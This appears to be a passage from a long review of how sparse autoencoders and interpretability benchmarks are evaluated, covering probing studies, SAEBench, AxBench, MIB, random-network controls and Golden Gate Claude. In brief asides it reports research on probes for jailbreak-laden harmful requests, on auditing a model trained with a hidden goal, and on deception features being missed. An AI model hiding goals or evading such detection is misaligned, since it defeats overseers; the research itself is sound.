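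An autoencoder can nearly always rebuild activations more accurately by using more items, so a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of a design's quality. Researchers train several versions of each design and plot accuracy against the number of active items. If one design is more accurate at every number of items, it has the better trade-off.

### A better score with less meaningful items

The trade-off can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a model has two features, "French" and "food", and represents each with its own activation. Two autoencoders are each limited to one dictionary item per text. The first has one item for French and one for food. The second has separate items for French text that isn't about food, food text that isn't in French, and French text about food.

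| Text | Activations | Rebuilt by the first | Rebuilt by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| French news report | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English recipe | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| French recipe | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Total squared error | | 1 | 0 |
| Explained variance | | 25% | 100% |

(Always guessing the average, 0.67 for both activations, would give a total squared error of 1.33.)

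The second autoencoder gets a much better reconstruction score, although it has no item for French. A researcher who found its first item by looking at news reports might label it "French", use it to detect French text, and miss every French recipe. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary with an item for every possible list of activations. It would rebuild every list perfectly with one item at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

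### Eight designs in fifteen months

The wave of research began in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study that extracted many interpretable features from a very small language model. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024.

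Three of these designs appeared within about three months. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Gated design, which decides whether an item is present separately from how strong it is, and penalises only the first decision. This solved the shrinkage problem. Their headline result was that Gated autoencoders needed half as many active items for a comparable reconstruction. In June, Gao and colleagues presented TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest items. Its trade-off between the number of active items and reconstruction accuracy was better than the original design's and about the same as Gated's. In July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, another DeepMind design, and reported more accurate reconstructions than Gated or TopK for the same number of active items.

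The designers knew the score's limits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called their metrics imperfect proxies and asked 12 raters to judge items from both designs without knowing which design each item came from. The raters found Gated items slightly more interpretable, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06), so the researchers claimed only that the two designs were comparable. Gao and colleagues wrote that improving the trade-off was not the end goal, and added tests such as whether the dictionary contained features they expected to find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used the indirect-object task to compare autoencoders with features that researchers had defined in advance. The autoencoders' items were interpretable but controlled the model less well than the predefined features.

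Researchers did run other tests, but each new design was supposed to beat the last on the trade-off. Halving the number of active items is an impressive claim, but "comparably interpretable" means that, as far as the raters could tell, the new items were no easier to understand.

### DeepMind's retrospective

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. It had hoped they would turn any list of activations into something people could read, which would have made many other problems easier. In December 2025, the team wrote that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether this was possible.

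The team learned that the method still worked on the largest models, and it found designs that reduced the error. But a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly more accurate autoencoder would let a researcher do. Larger dictionaries also kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error was not just noise.

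The team thought it had made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that researchers use to judge progress towards a goal they cannot yet measure. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable items would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier. The team could test that prediction with an experiment, but not by improving the trade-off.

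### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published that experiment in March 2025. They trained probes to detect when a user of Google's Gemma 2 was asking for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a count of its words. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and innocent requests different from those used in training, so a probe that had learned superficial cues would fail.

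The team measured the chance that a probe would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the activations, scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single dictionary item could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 items could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

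The reconstructions lacked some of the necessary information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A reconstruction can therefore appear to keep nearly all the information a task needs if it is tested only on familiar data.

The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders because of this experiment and similar results elsewhere, including those from AxBench, a steering benchmark on which simple methods beat autoencoders. Smith and colleagues recommended that future work focus "much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more on understanding why autoencoders fail. They suspected the field had invested too much in autoencoders, though they did not say autoencoders were useless.

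### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues had published a study of the same question a month earlier, using 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They thought autoencoders might help most when ordinary probes struggle, so they also tested them with very small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar data.

They imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on a validation set, which is data reserved for making such choices. They then added autoencoder probes to the options and compared the two sets of choices on separate test data. Under normal conditions, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average advantage under the harder conditions either.

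A plausible label can fit the examples it came from even when the item does not represent the general concept. A language model had described one item as "mentions of living rooms", and the item detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the item did not respond to the French phrase at all.

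Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, using a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline had been too weak. Most of their own probes read the activations at the last token only, whereas Anthropic's had combined information from every token. They therefore tried this too, first for the autoencoders alone and then for both sides:

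| Comparison | Datasets on which an autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|
| Both sides read the last token | 2.2% |
| Autoencoder probes read every token, baselines the last | 19.6% |
| Both sides can read every token | 8.7% |

A researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a ninefold improvement, but more than half of it disappeared once the baselines also had access to every token.

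In an online post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, who signed it Subhash and Josh, described how often this happened. They had wanted autoencoders to outperform other methods, and promising results repeatedly misled them until they built a better baseline. For example, autoencoders seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers used the test results to pick the best method. They could not reliably pick the better method in advance.

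Kantamneni and colleagues also tested all eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and co-author Josh Engels concluded that better reconstruction had not led to better probing. They added that results were much the same on most of the practical tests in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for autoencoders.

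A reader of their post objected that even an ideal autoencoder, whose dictionary contained exactly the model's own features, might do worse than an ordinary probe. The model might not represent "front-page headline" as a feature at all, or might do so only at a layer the researchers didn't probe. An ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues, which an autoencoder probe limited to a few dictionary items can't do. Kantamneni and colleagues concede in their paper that the true features might offer only a mild advantage, and that probing is a proxy. Their results are good evidence that autoencoders rarely improve classifiers, but showing whether a dictionary contains the model's features would require knowing what those features are.

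### When researchers know the right answer

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They added about 20 of these together to make each list of activations. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active items. They counted a feature as recovered if a dictionary item pointed in nearly the same direction.

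When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance or slightly more, but recovered almost none of the features. One closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as researchers have found in real models. All four designs had the same reconstruction score, explaining about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. All four mainly recovered the most common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction. This bias is worrying for safety research, since a model may rarely use the features involved in deception.

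The reconstruction score did better in a second artificial test, SynthSAEBench, whose features tend to occur together in more realistic ways. With 20 active items, the results were:

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

(A similarity of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

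Korznikov and colleagues present this as confirmation, because three of the four designs have high explained variance and low similarity. But explained variance ranks the four designs correctly, so a researcher could have used it to choose between them. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from 77 per cent explained variance that the dictionary was mostly right.

### Partly random autoencoders

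Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues built partly random autoencoders as null models. In two versions, they fixed either the dictionary or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a third, the dictionary items could move during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. If the standard tests detect real features, fully trained autoencoders should do much better than these null models.

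They measured explained variance and tried two practical tests. One was to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single item. The other was to edit a fact by replacing some of the item strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. These are the results for one design, BatchTopK, at a middle layer of a small Gemma model:

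| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Dictionary kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also calculated an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of an item predicts when the item is active. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose dictionary was kept near random scored 0.88. Items from the partly random versions had sensible descriptions, such as words expressing kindness. With tens of thousands of items, some will match almost any concept by chance. Other researchers have found seemingly meaningful items even in autoencoders applied to untrained language models.

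Smith and colleagues had noticed a different weakness in the average interpretability score. It could be high even if a few unintelligible items accounted for nearly all the activity, as long as most of the dictionary consisted of items for particular pairs of words, which are easy to describe but rarely active. They recommended giving more weight to items that are active more often.

The claim that partly random autoencoders "match" trained ones is somewhat too strong. The paper's summary compares the trained version with whichever random version did best on each test, and no single random version did best on all of them. Across several layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. They did better in all 30 on explained variance, the much-criticised reconstruction score. That score was therefore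 the most reliable at telling trained autoencoders from partly random ones, although it does not measure whether their items are meaningful.

The near-random dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, so training had a lot of room to improve it. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to almost any other direction, the score for editing facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for detecting concepts from 0.66 to 0.64. So a dictionary can get much of a good score on these tests without learning the right directions.

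Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not judging autoencoders themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should train the same random versions alongside it. A single autoencoder of this kind takes about 12 hours to train on one graphics card, so researchers could have run this control in 2024.

### The case for discovery

Defenders of autoencoders say classification was never the method's main purpose. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect labeled examples and train a probe, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

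DeepMind's retrospective accepts this, and calls autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. Its examples include items that track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Steering with them changed whether the model said it didn't know the answer. The team found this notable because the search that found the items made no reference to refusing to answer. In another case, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal used an autoencoder to help uncover it. The team cautions that the investigators' data contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

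Autoencoders also helped reveal flaws in datasets in the two studies that found them worse than ordinary probes at classification. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best items for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so any probe could have separated the two groups by detecting question marks. They fixed the data, which helped the ordinary probes too and may have made the autoencoders look worse by comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to discover that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and checking what it responded to. The autoencoder's advantage was convenience, since tools for browsing its items already existed.

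Failure at one use is therefore weak evidence that autoencoders will fail at another. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that harmful intent might be a poor match for autoencoders while other important tasks suited them. But the overall record worried them. They argued that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods.

How much the failures matter also depends on what people had hoped for. Sam Marks had used autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a classifier. Replying to Smith and colleagues' post, he wrote that he had always treated them as a rough way of grouping activations. He thought people who had expected a complete and accurate list of a model's features should revise their views substantially. He still thought interpretability could be valuable without labelled examples of what is to be removed. But he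 accepted that simply deleting certain words had also worked well on his gender-bias task, which made his own success less impressive.

Claims of discovery also need baselines. A striking item shows that an autoencoder can suggest a good idea, but not that it does so more often than reading the model's outputs or grouping activations with a method that needs less compute. This comparison matters more given Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly random autoencoders also produce items that look meaningful. The items that track a model's knowledge are better evidence than most because the researchers then tested them by steering.

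### What the testimony establishes

The retrospective is good evidence that a metric influenced what a leading team worked on, because the team members knew how they had chosen their work and were criticising themselves. The comparison of eight designs supports their account without relying on anyone's memory, since the reconstruction trade-off improved while probing did not detectably improve. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing the score did not obviously harm usefulness but did little to increase it.

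Validation also lagged behind the development of new autoencoders. Researchers had published eight designs by early 2025, when Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature. They cited three studies in which autoencoders had helped with a practical task and knew of only two in which they had not. Researchers had used the reconstruction score from the start, so this was not a decline from an earlier, stricter standard. Bricken and colleagues had already reported the number of active items and the loss recovered in 2023.

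The team is less convincing when it says that practical tests would have made progress faster. It made that judgement in hindsight, in an essay recommending a new research process built around proxy tasks, so it had a reason to blame the old measure. Early practical tests might also have been hard to learn from. Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly difficult to decide how much any success or failure should change their minds, and after their experiment they were less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat an ordinary probe.

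Neither the retrospective nor Subhash and Josh's post attributes the choice of metric to a deadline, a funder or an employer. Kantamneni and colleagues explain it more simply, saying that researchers had no list of true features to check against and that reconstruction error was easy to optimise. Researchers who can train and score an autoencoder in a day can produce designs as quickly as they appeared in 2024 without anyone hurrying them, even if the pace looks like a race. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who worked on both DeepMind designs, also helped expose the problem through the March 2025 experiment and the study of 113 datasets.

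## Benchmarks for interpretability methods, and tests of those benchmarks

Casper wanted benchmarks because he thought they would make interpretability more rigorous. In 2025 Zach Furman doubted that the field could trust benchmarks as the rest of machine learning does. Most machine-learning researchers can work quickly, with weak statistics, because a public score, such as accuracy at labelling photographs, soon exposes ideas that don't work. Furman argued that interpretability researchers had copied these fast habits although they have no score for whether an explanation of a network is true. He thought the field had therefore jumped from heat maps to neurons to sparse autoencoders, and that each had stalled when later tests found that much of the insight was noise or held only in selected cases. He admitted that this was perhaps a bit harsh, and thought autoencoders might still be somewhat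 promising.

Furman cited *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* to show how easily researchers can fool themselves. The study applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the 6502, a simple computer chip that engineers understand completely. These tools included removing parts to see what failed and measuring what each part responded to. The results were plausible but missed how the chip works. Suppose that removing one transistor stops one game from running but not two others. A researcher might conclude that the transistor is specialised for that game, when it belongs to a general-purpose adder that the other games use differently. Removing parts of a neural network, known as ablation, can mislead in the same way.

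One of the creators of InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, replied that the chip also suggests a remedy, which is to test interpretability methods on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Furman liked the idea but saw a dilemma. Researchers can't be sure which mechanism a network learned through ordinary training, but a network forced to learn a chosen mechanism may no longer resemble the ones they want to understand. He thought such benchmarks were valuable, but not trustworthy enough for researchers to pursue higher scores without the usual scientific checks.

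Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 deal differently with the lack of a known correct answer. InterpBench builds a known answer into the network, while the other three mostly rely on a hypothesis, existing labels or text from a language model.

### Networks with a built-in answer

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Researchers could already compile a program directly into a network's weights, but most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, which makes it very unlike an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to imitate the programs' internal steps as well as their answers.

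Suppose a program adds two numbers and doubles the total, and the researchers want one attention head in a network to hold the total. For the inputs 1 and 2, the total is 3 and the program outputs 6. If they replace that total with 7, the total for the inputs 3 and 4, the program outputs 14. They make the same swap in the network by copying the head's activation from the run on 3 and 4 into the run on 1 and 2, and penalise the network unless it also outputs 14. They also swap the activations of heads that should play no part, and penalise any change in the output. An earlier training method lacked this second penalty, and networks trained with it did some of the computation outside the intended circuit.

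In InterpBench, circuit-finding methods score every connection in a network. A method's result is the chance that a random connection inside the circuit scores higher than a random one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On 16 of the networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison found the two about equally good, but it used circuits that people had worked out by hand as the correct answers. Those circuits may be wrong or incomplete, so InterpBench provides better evidence.

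The benchmark still faces Furman's dilemma. Training the networks to match the programs perfectly left them with very small gradients, which measure how much a slight change inside the network would change its output. Subnetwork probing, unlike ACDC, relies on gradients, so the training method may explain part of the difference between them. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the circuit did affect the answer, so even these circuits may not be entirely correct. Each network also performs only one simple task. Gupta and colleagues recommend the benchmark mainly for ruling methods out, since a method that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a leading model.

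### A good score and the wrong circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines one network of this kind with four ordinary language models. Part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, on tasks that include indirect objects, arithmetic and school science questions. Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so Mueller and colleagues fixed the replacement prompts in advance, tested circuits of ten sizes and kept some of the test data private. They also split faithfulness into two measures, one of the circuit's performance and one of its distance from the full model. A circuit that favours the right answer 120 per cent as strongly as the full model does earns extra credit on the first measure but loses 20 points on the second.

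These are some of the results for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Distance from the full model, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit, artificial network (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fast approximation to patching, in several steps | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learning which connections to switch off | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Cruder approximation, using average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
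| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit in the artificial network. The cruder approximation scored poorly on GPT-2 small but was among the best at finding the circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone. The two columns also come from different networks, so a stronger test would measure both on the artificial network, to see whether a method can reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly with the wrong connections. Still, anyone who chose a method by its score on GPT-2 small would have chosen the one that did worst on the only network whose correct circuit is known.

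The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. It derives the right answer from a hypothesis about how the model works. For 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5, carries 1 and gets 42. For 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If a model also carries digits, copying its "carry" signal from the second sum into the first should make it answer 32 instead of 42. The benchmark copies the signal at the location a method identifies and counts how often the model gives the predicted answer.

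A method that learns directions by training on such swaps did best. Dictionary items from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than ordinary neurons. For example, the researchers looked for where Gemma 2 represents the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, the swaps worked 77 per cent of the time with the trained directions, 63 per cent with neurons, 51 per cent with dictionary items and 44 per cent with the entire activation.

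On the carrying task, every method performed at chance in Gemma 2. The methods may all be too weak, or the model may not carry digits. A high score is good evidence for both the method and the hypothesis, but a low score doesn't show whether the method or the hypothesis failed.

Researchers later competed to improve these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most successful ways of finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. Entrants made large gains in finding quantities by using non-linear methods. These methods may detect signals that simpler ones miss, but a flexible enough method can also learn part of the task itself. Running the same methods on an untrained network would help to show how much each of these contributes to the gains.

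### Existing labels as a substitute

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on concepts that already had labels, such as professions. It has eight measures, including reconstruction and the automated interpretability score. Another measures arbitrary gaps in what an item detects. For example, an item for words beginning with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss the rest because more specific items respond to those words instead.

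Another measure tests whether an autoencoder can remove a bias. Researchers train a probe to recognise professions from data in which, say, all the doctors are men, so the probe learns gender as well. They then delete the dictionary items most closely associated with gender. If those items capture gender and little else, the probe should then recognise professions better.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, was slightly worse at reconstruction but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active items. However, its advantage at removing bias did not appear in a smaller language model, and it came last of four designs when Korznikov and colleagues compared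 dictionaries against known artificial features. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the eight measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

### Autoencoders against a plain prompt

SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with entirely different methods on two Gemma models. Its concepts came from published descriptions of dictionary items, and a language model had generated most of those descriptions. Another language model wrote texts containing each concept and, for the test, misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense. Each method had to identify the texts that contained the concept.

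For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept while it answered an unrelated request. A language model judged the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score penalises weakness in any of the three:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. These are average results, where guessing would score 0.5 on detection:

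| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder item with the matching published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder item chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

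The steering result is damaging for autoencoders because a user can just ask the model for what they want. The detection result is less clear. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the dictionary item, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoder often had a suitable item but the published description led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the autoencoders' weak performance. The detection test also looks easy, because texts written to contain a concept tend to use words associated with it, and a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

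In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up the problem with the descriptions by matching dictionary items to the tags that people give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, such as "baseball". For each site, they discarded items with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, steering with these items scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and well above AxBench's result for the difference between averages. Autoencoders can therefore beat some simple baselines, as Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the paper's full title, but they did not beat the simplest one, a prompt.

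The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because AxBench had tested LoRA on different concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen tested only their most promising items. Prompts also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because the labels were simpler. But the steered answers included the requested concept almost as well as the prompted ones did, so the labels were mostly right. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that matched the topic but received a zero from the judge for including the concept. A low AxBench score can therefore result from a poor autoencoder, a poor label or a mistake by the judge.

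### Testing scores on random networks

Several of these benchmarks use a language model's judgment instead of a known correct answer. One way to test such a measure is to apply it where there is nothing to find. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 for heat maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and redrew the heat map at each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change drastically. Some did, but maps from other popular methods hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which people find convincing because the edges are in the picture.

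Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made several random versions of each model. One was the model before training. In another, they replaced each set of weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on every version and had a language model describe 100 items from each. That language model then had to use each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the item.

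Trained and random models often had similar scores, particularly among the larger models, and their reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored noticeably higher, which agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

In a further version, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and scores fell to about chance. This helps to explain the other results. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn an item for that word. A language model can describe such an item perfectly ("the word 'Tuesday'") and get a high score, even though the network has learned nothing. Items in random models did tend to respond to only one word or a few, while items in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety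 of words, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract concepts.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Language may already consist of many concepts that each appear rarely, and a random network may largely preserve this structure. Alternatively, random networks may strengthen such structure or even create it. In both cases the descriptions could be true, since an item described as responding to "Tuesday" may do exactly that. But the score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues exposed much the same weakness using a trained model and partly random autoencoders, whose dictionaries were partly untrained.

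### Auditing SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, a benchmark he had helped to create. He first ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. Scores on a probing test that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues typically varied by 0.2 per cent. The worst measure was targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting the items for one profession harms only the probe for that profession. Its scores varied by 16 to 39 per cent when the test deleted few items.

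Next he followed four autoencoders through training. With 500 items deleted, scores for targeted probe perturbation and bias removal fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The bias removal score also fell for two of the four autoencoders at its standard setting of ten items.

A measure can give consistent results that are wrong, so Chanin also created artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. He could not check the automated interpretability score or the fact-editing test this way, because they need real text or a real language model. He ranked the autoencoders by how closely their dictionaries matched the true features, then compared that ranking with the ones produced by ordinary probing, bias removal and targeted probe perturbation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree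 completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn, ordinary probing tests had correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. Bias removal had a correlation of 0.65 when the test deleted ten items, and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with ten deletions, bias removal ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the trained ones.

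Chanin recommends that researchers stop using bias removal and targeted probe perturbation. Matryoshka had come first on five measures, including these two, so the case for that design is now weaker, though the other three results still support it.

The remaining measures can distinguish very different autoencoders but often fail to distinguish the small changes that researchers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Researchers may also have relied on reconstruction for so long because its scores reliably detect small changes, which most of the more meaningful tests don't.

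### Whether interpretable items are more useful

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a weak link between how interpretable an autoencoder's items are and how useful it is for controlling a model, although researchers often assume that the two go together. The study trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, and measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and usefulness with AxBench's steering score. The rank correlation was about 0.3. In a randomly chosen pair of these autoencoders, the more interpretable one would also be better at steering about 65 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The relationship was strongest in autoencoders with about 50 active items, and there was no clear relationship in those with 500 or more.

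To find the items best for steering, they then amplified one item at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Choosing the items with the largest effects improved steering scores by about 52 per cent over the best existing selection method. Among the chosen items, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance disappeared.

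There is good reason to expect this, because the automated score concerns the inputs that activate an item, while steering depends on what the item does to the output. An item may activate almost only on French text, for example, and have little effect on what the model writes. However, the study is subject to the faults of both benchmarks. If a description is wrong, AxBench tests the item on the wrong concept, and noise in either score would make any real correlation between them look weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen chose items by how well they matched people's tags and found that these items usually steered the model towards the tagged topic. They also found that autoencoders with few active items were not much better for steering. Interpretability may therefore predict usefulness better than the correlation of 0.3 suggests, provided the labels are good.

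### When a benchmark improves the evidence

InterpBench does most to strengthen validation, because a method that finds the wrong circuit gets a low score even if the circuit looks plausible. MIB's swapping tests are nearly as good when they succeed, because a swap has to produce the specific answer the researchers predicted. AxBench instead gives good evidence about whether a method is useful, mainly because it compares methods with simply asking the model, but a method could steer well without explaining anything. The automated interpretability score is the clearest case of a substitute for validation. It gives high scores to items that are easy to describe, which are also common in random networks. The score would be more informative if researchers always reported it beside the score for a random network, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

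The history of these benchmarks only partly supports the charge that measurable results lowered standards. AxBench and MIB exposed weaknesses in autoencoders that researchers had missed when they relied mainly on reconstruction and appealing examples. Benchmark builders also reported many of the faults in their own benchmarks, and Chanin's audit appeared 14 months after SAEBench.

But pressure for speed did have some influence on SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues required every test to finish within one to two hours per autoencoder, so that researchers could try out new designs quickly. They recommended the tests of bias removal and targeted probe perturbation partly because these avoid computationally heavy runs of the language model. These are the two tests that failed the audit. Each uses only two datasets, while the most reliable test uses 113. Pressure for speed can't fully explain the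 failures, because bias removal gave a perfect autoencoder a mediocre rank, and more data would not obviously correct that. For the noisier tests, though, Chanin's first suggestion is to use more datasets, which would make them slower.

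## Public demonstrations: Golden Gate Claude, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens

Most people outside the field know interpretability through demonstrations, not benchmark scores. A demonstration shows that a method worked at least once, but not how often it fails. To calculate an error rate, researchers have to count every attempt, including the ones nobody would choose as an example. Three of Anthropic's demonstrations reached a wide audience between 2024 and 2026, and they differed greatly in how much of this counting researchers had done.

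### A model obsessed with a bridge

In May 2024 Anthropic researchers reported training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features. One feature was active when the model processed mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages or a photograph of it. The researchers set this feature to ten times its highest recorded value and asked the model about its physical form. The model, which normally answered that it had none, said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

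Anthropic then let the public talk for one day to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Such a large push works even if the direction is only roughly right. Suppose the item's strength never exceeds 5 in ordinary text, and the researchers set it to 50. Suppose also that the model's own direction for the bridge has a similarity of 0.8 to the item's. The push still moves the activations 40 units along the model's direction, eight times the item's normal maximum. It also moves them 30 units in a direction that may have nothing to do with the bridge.

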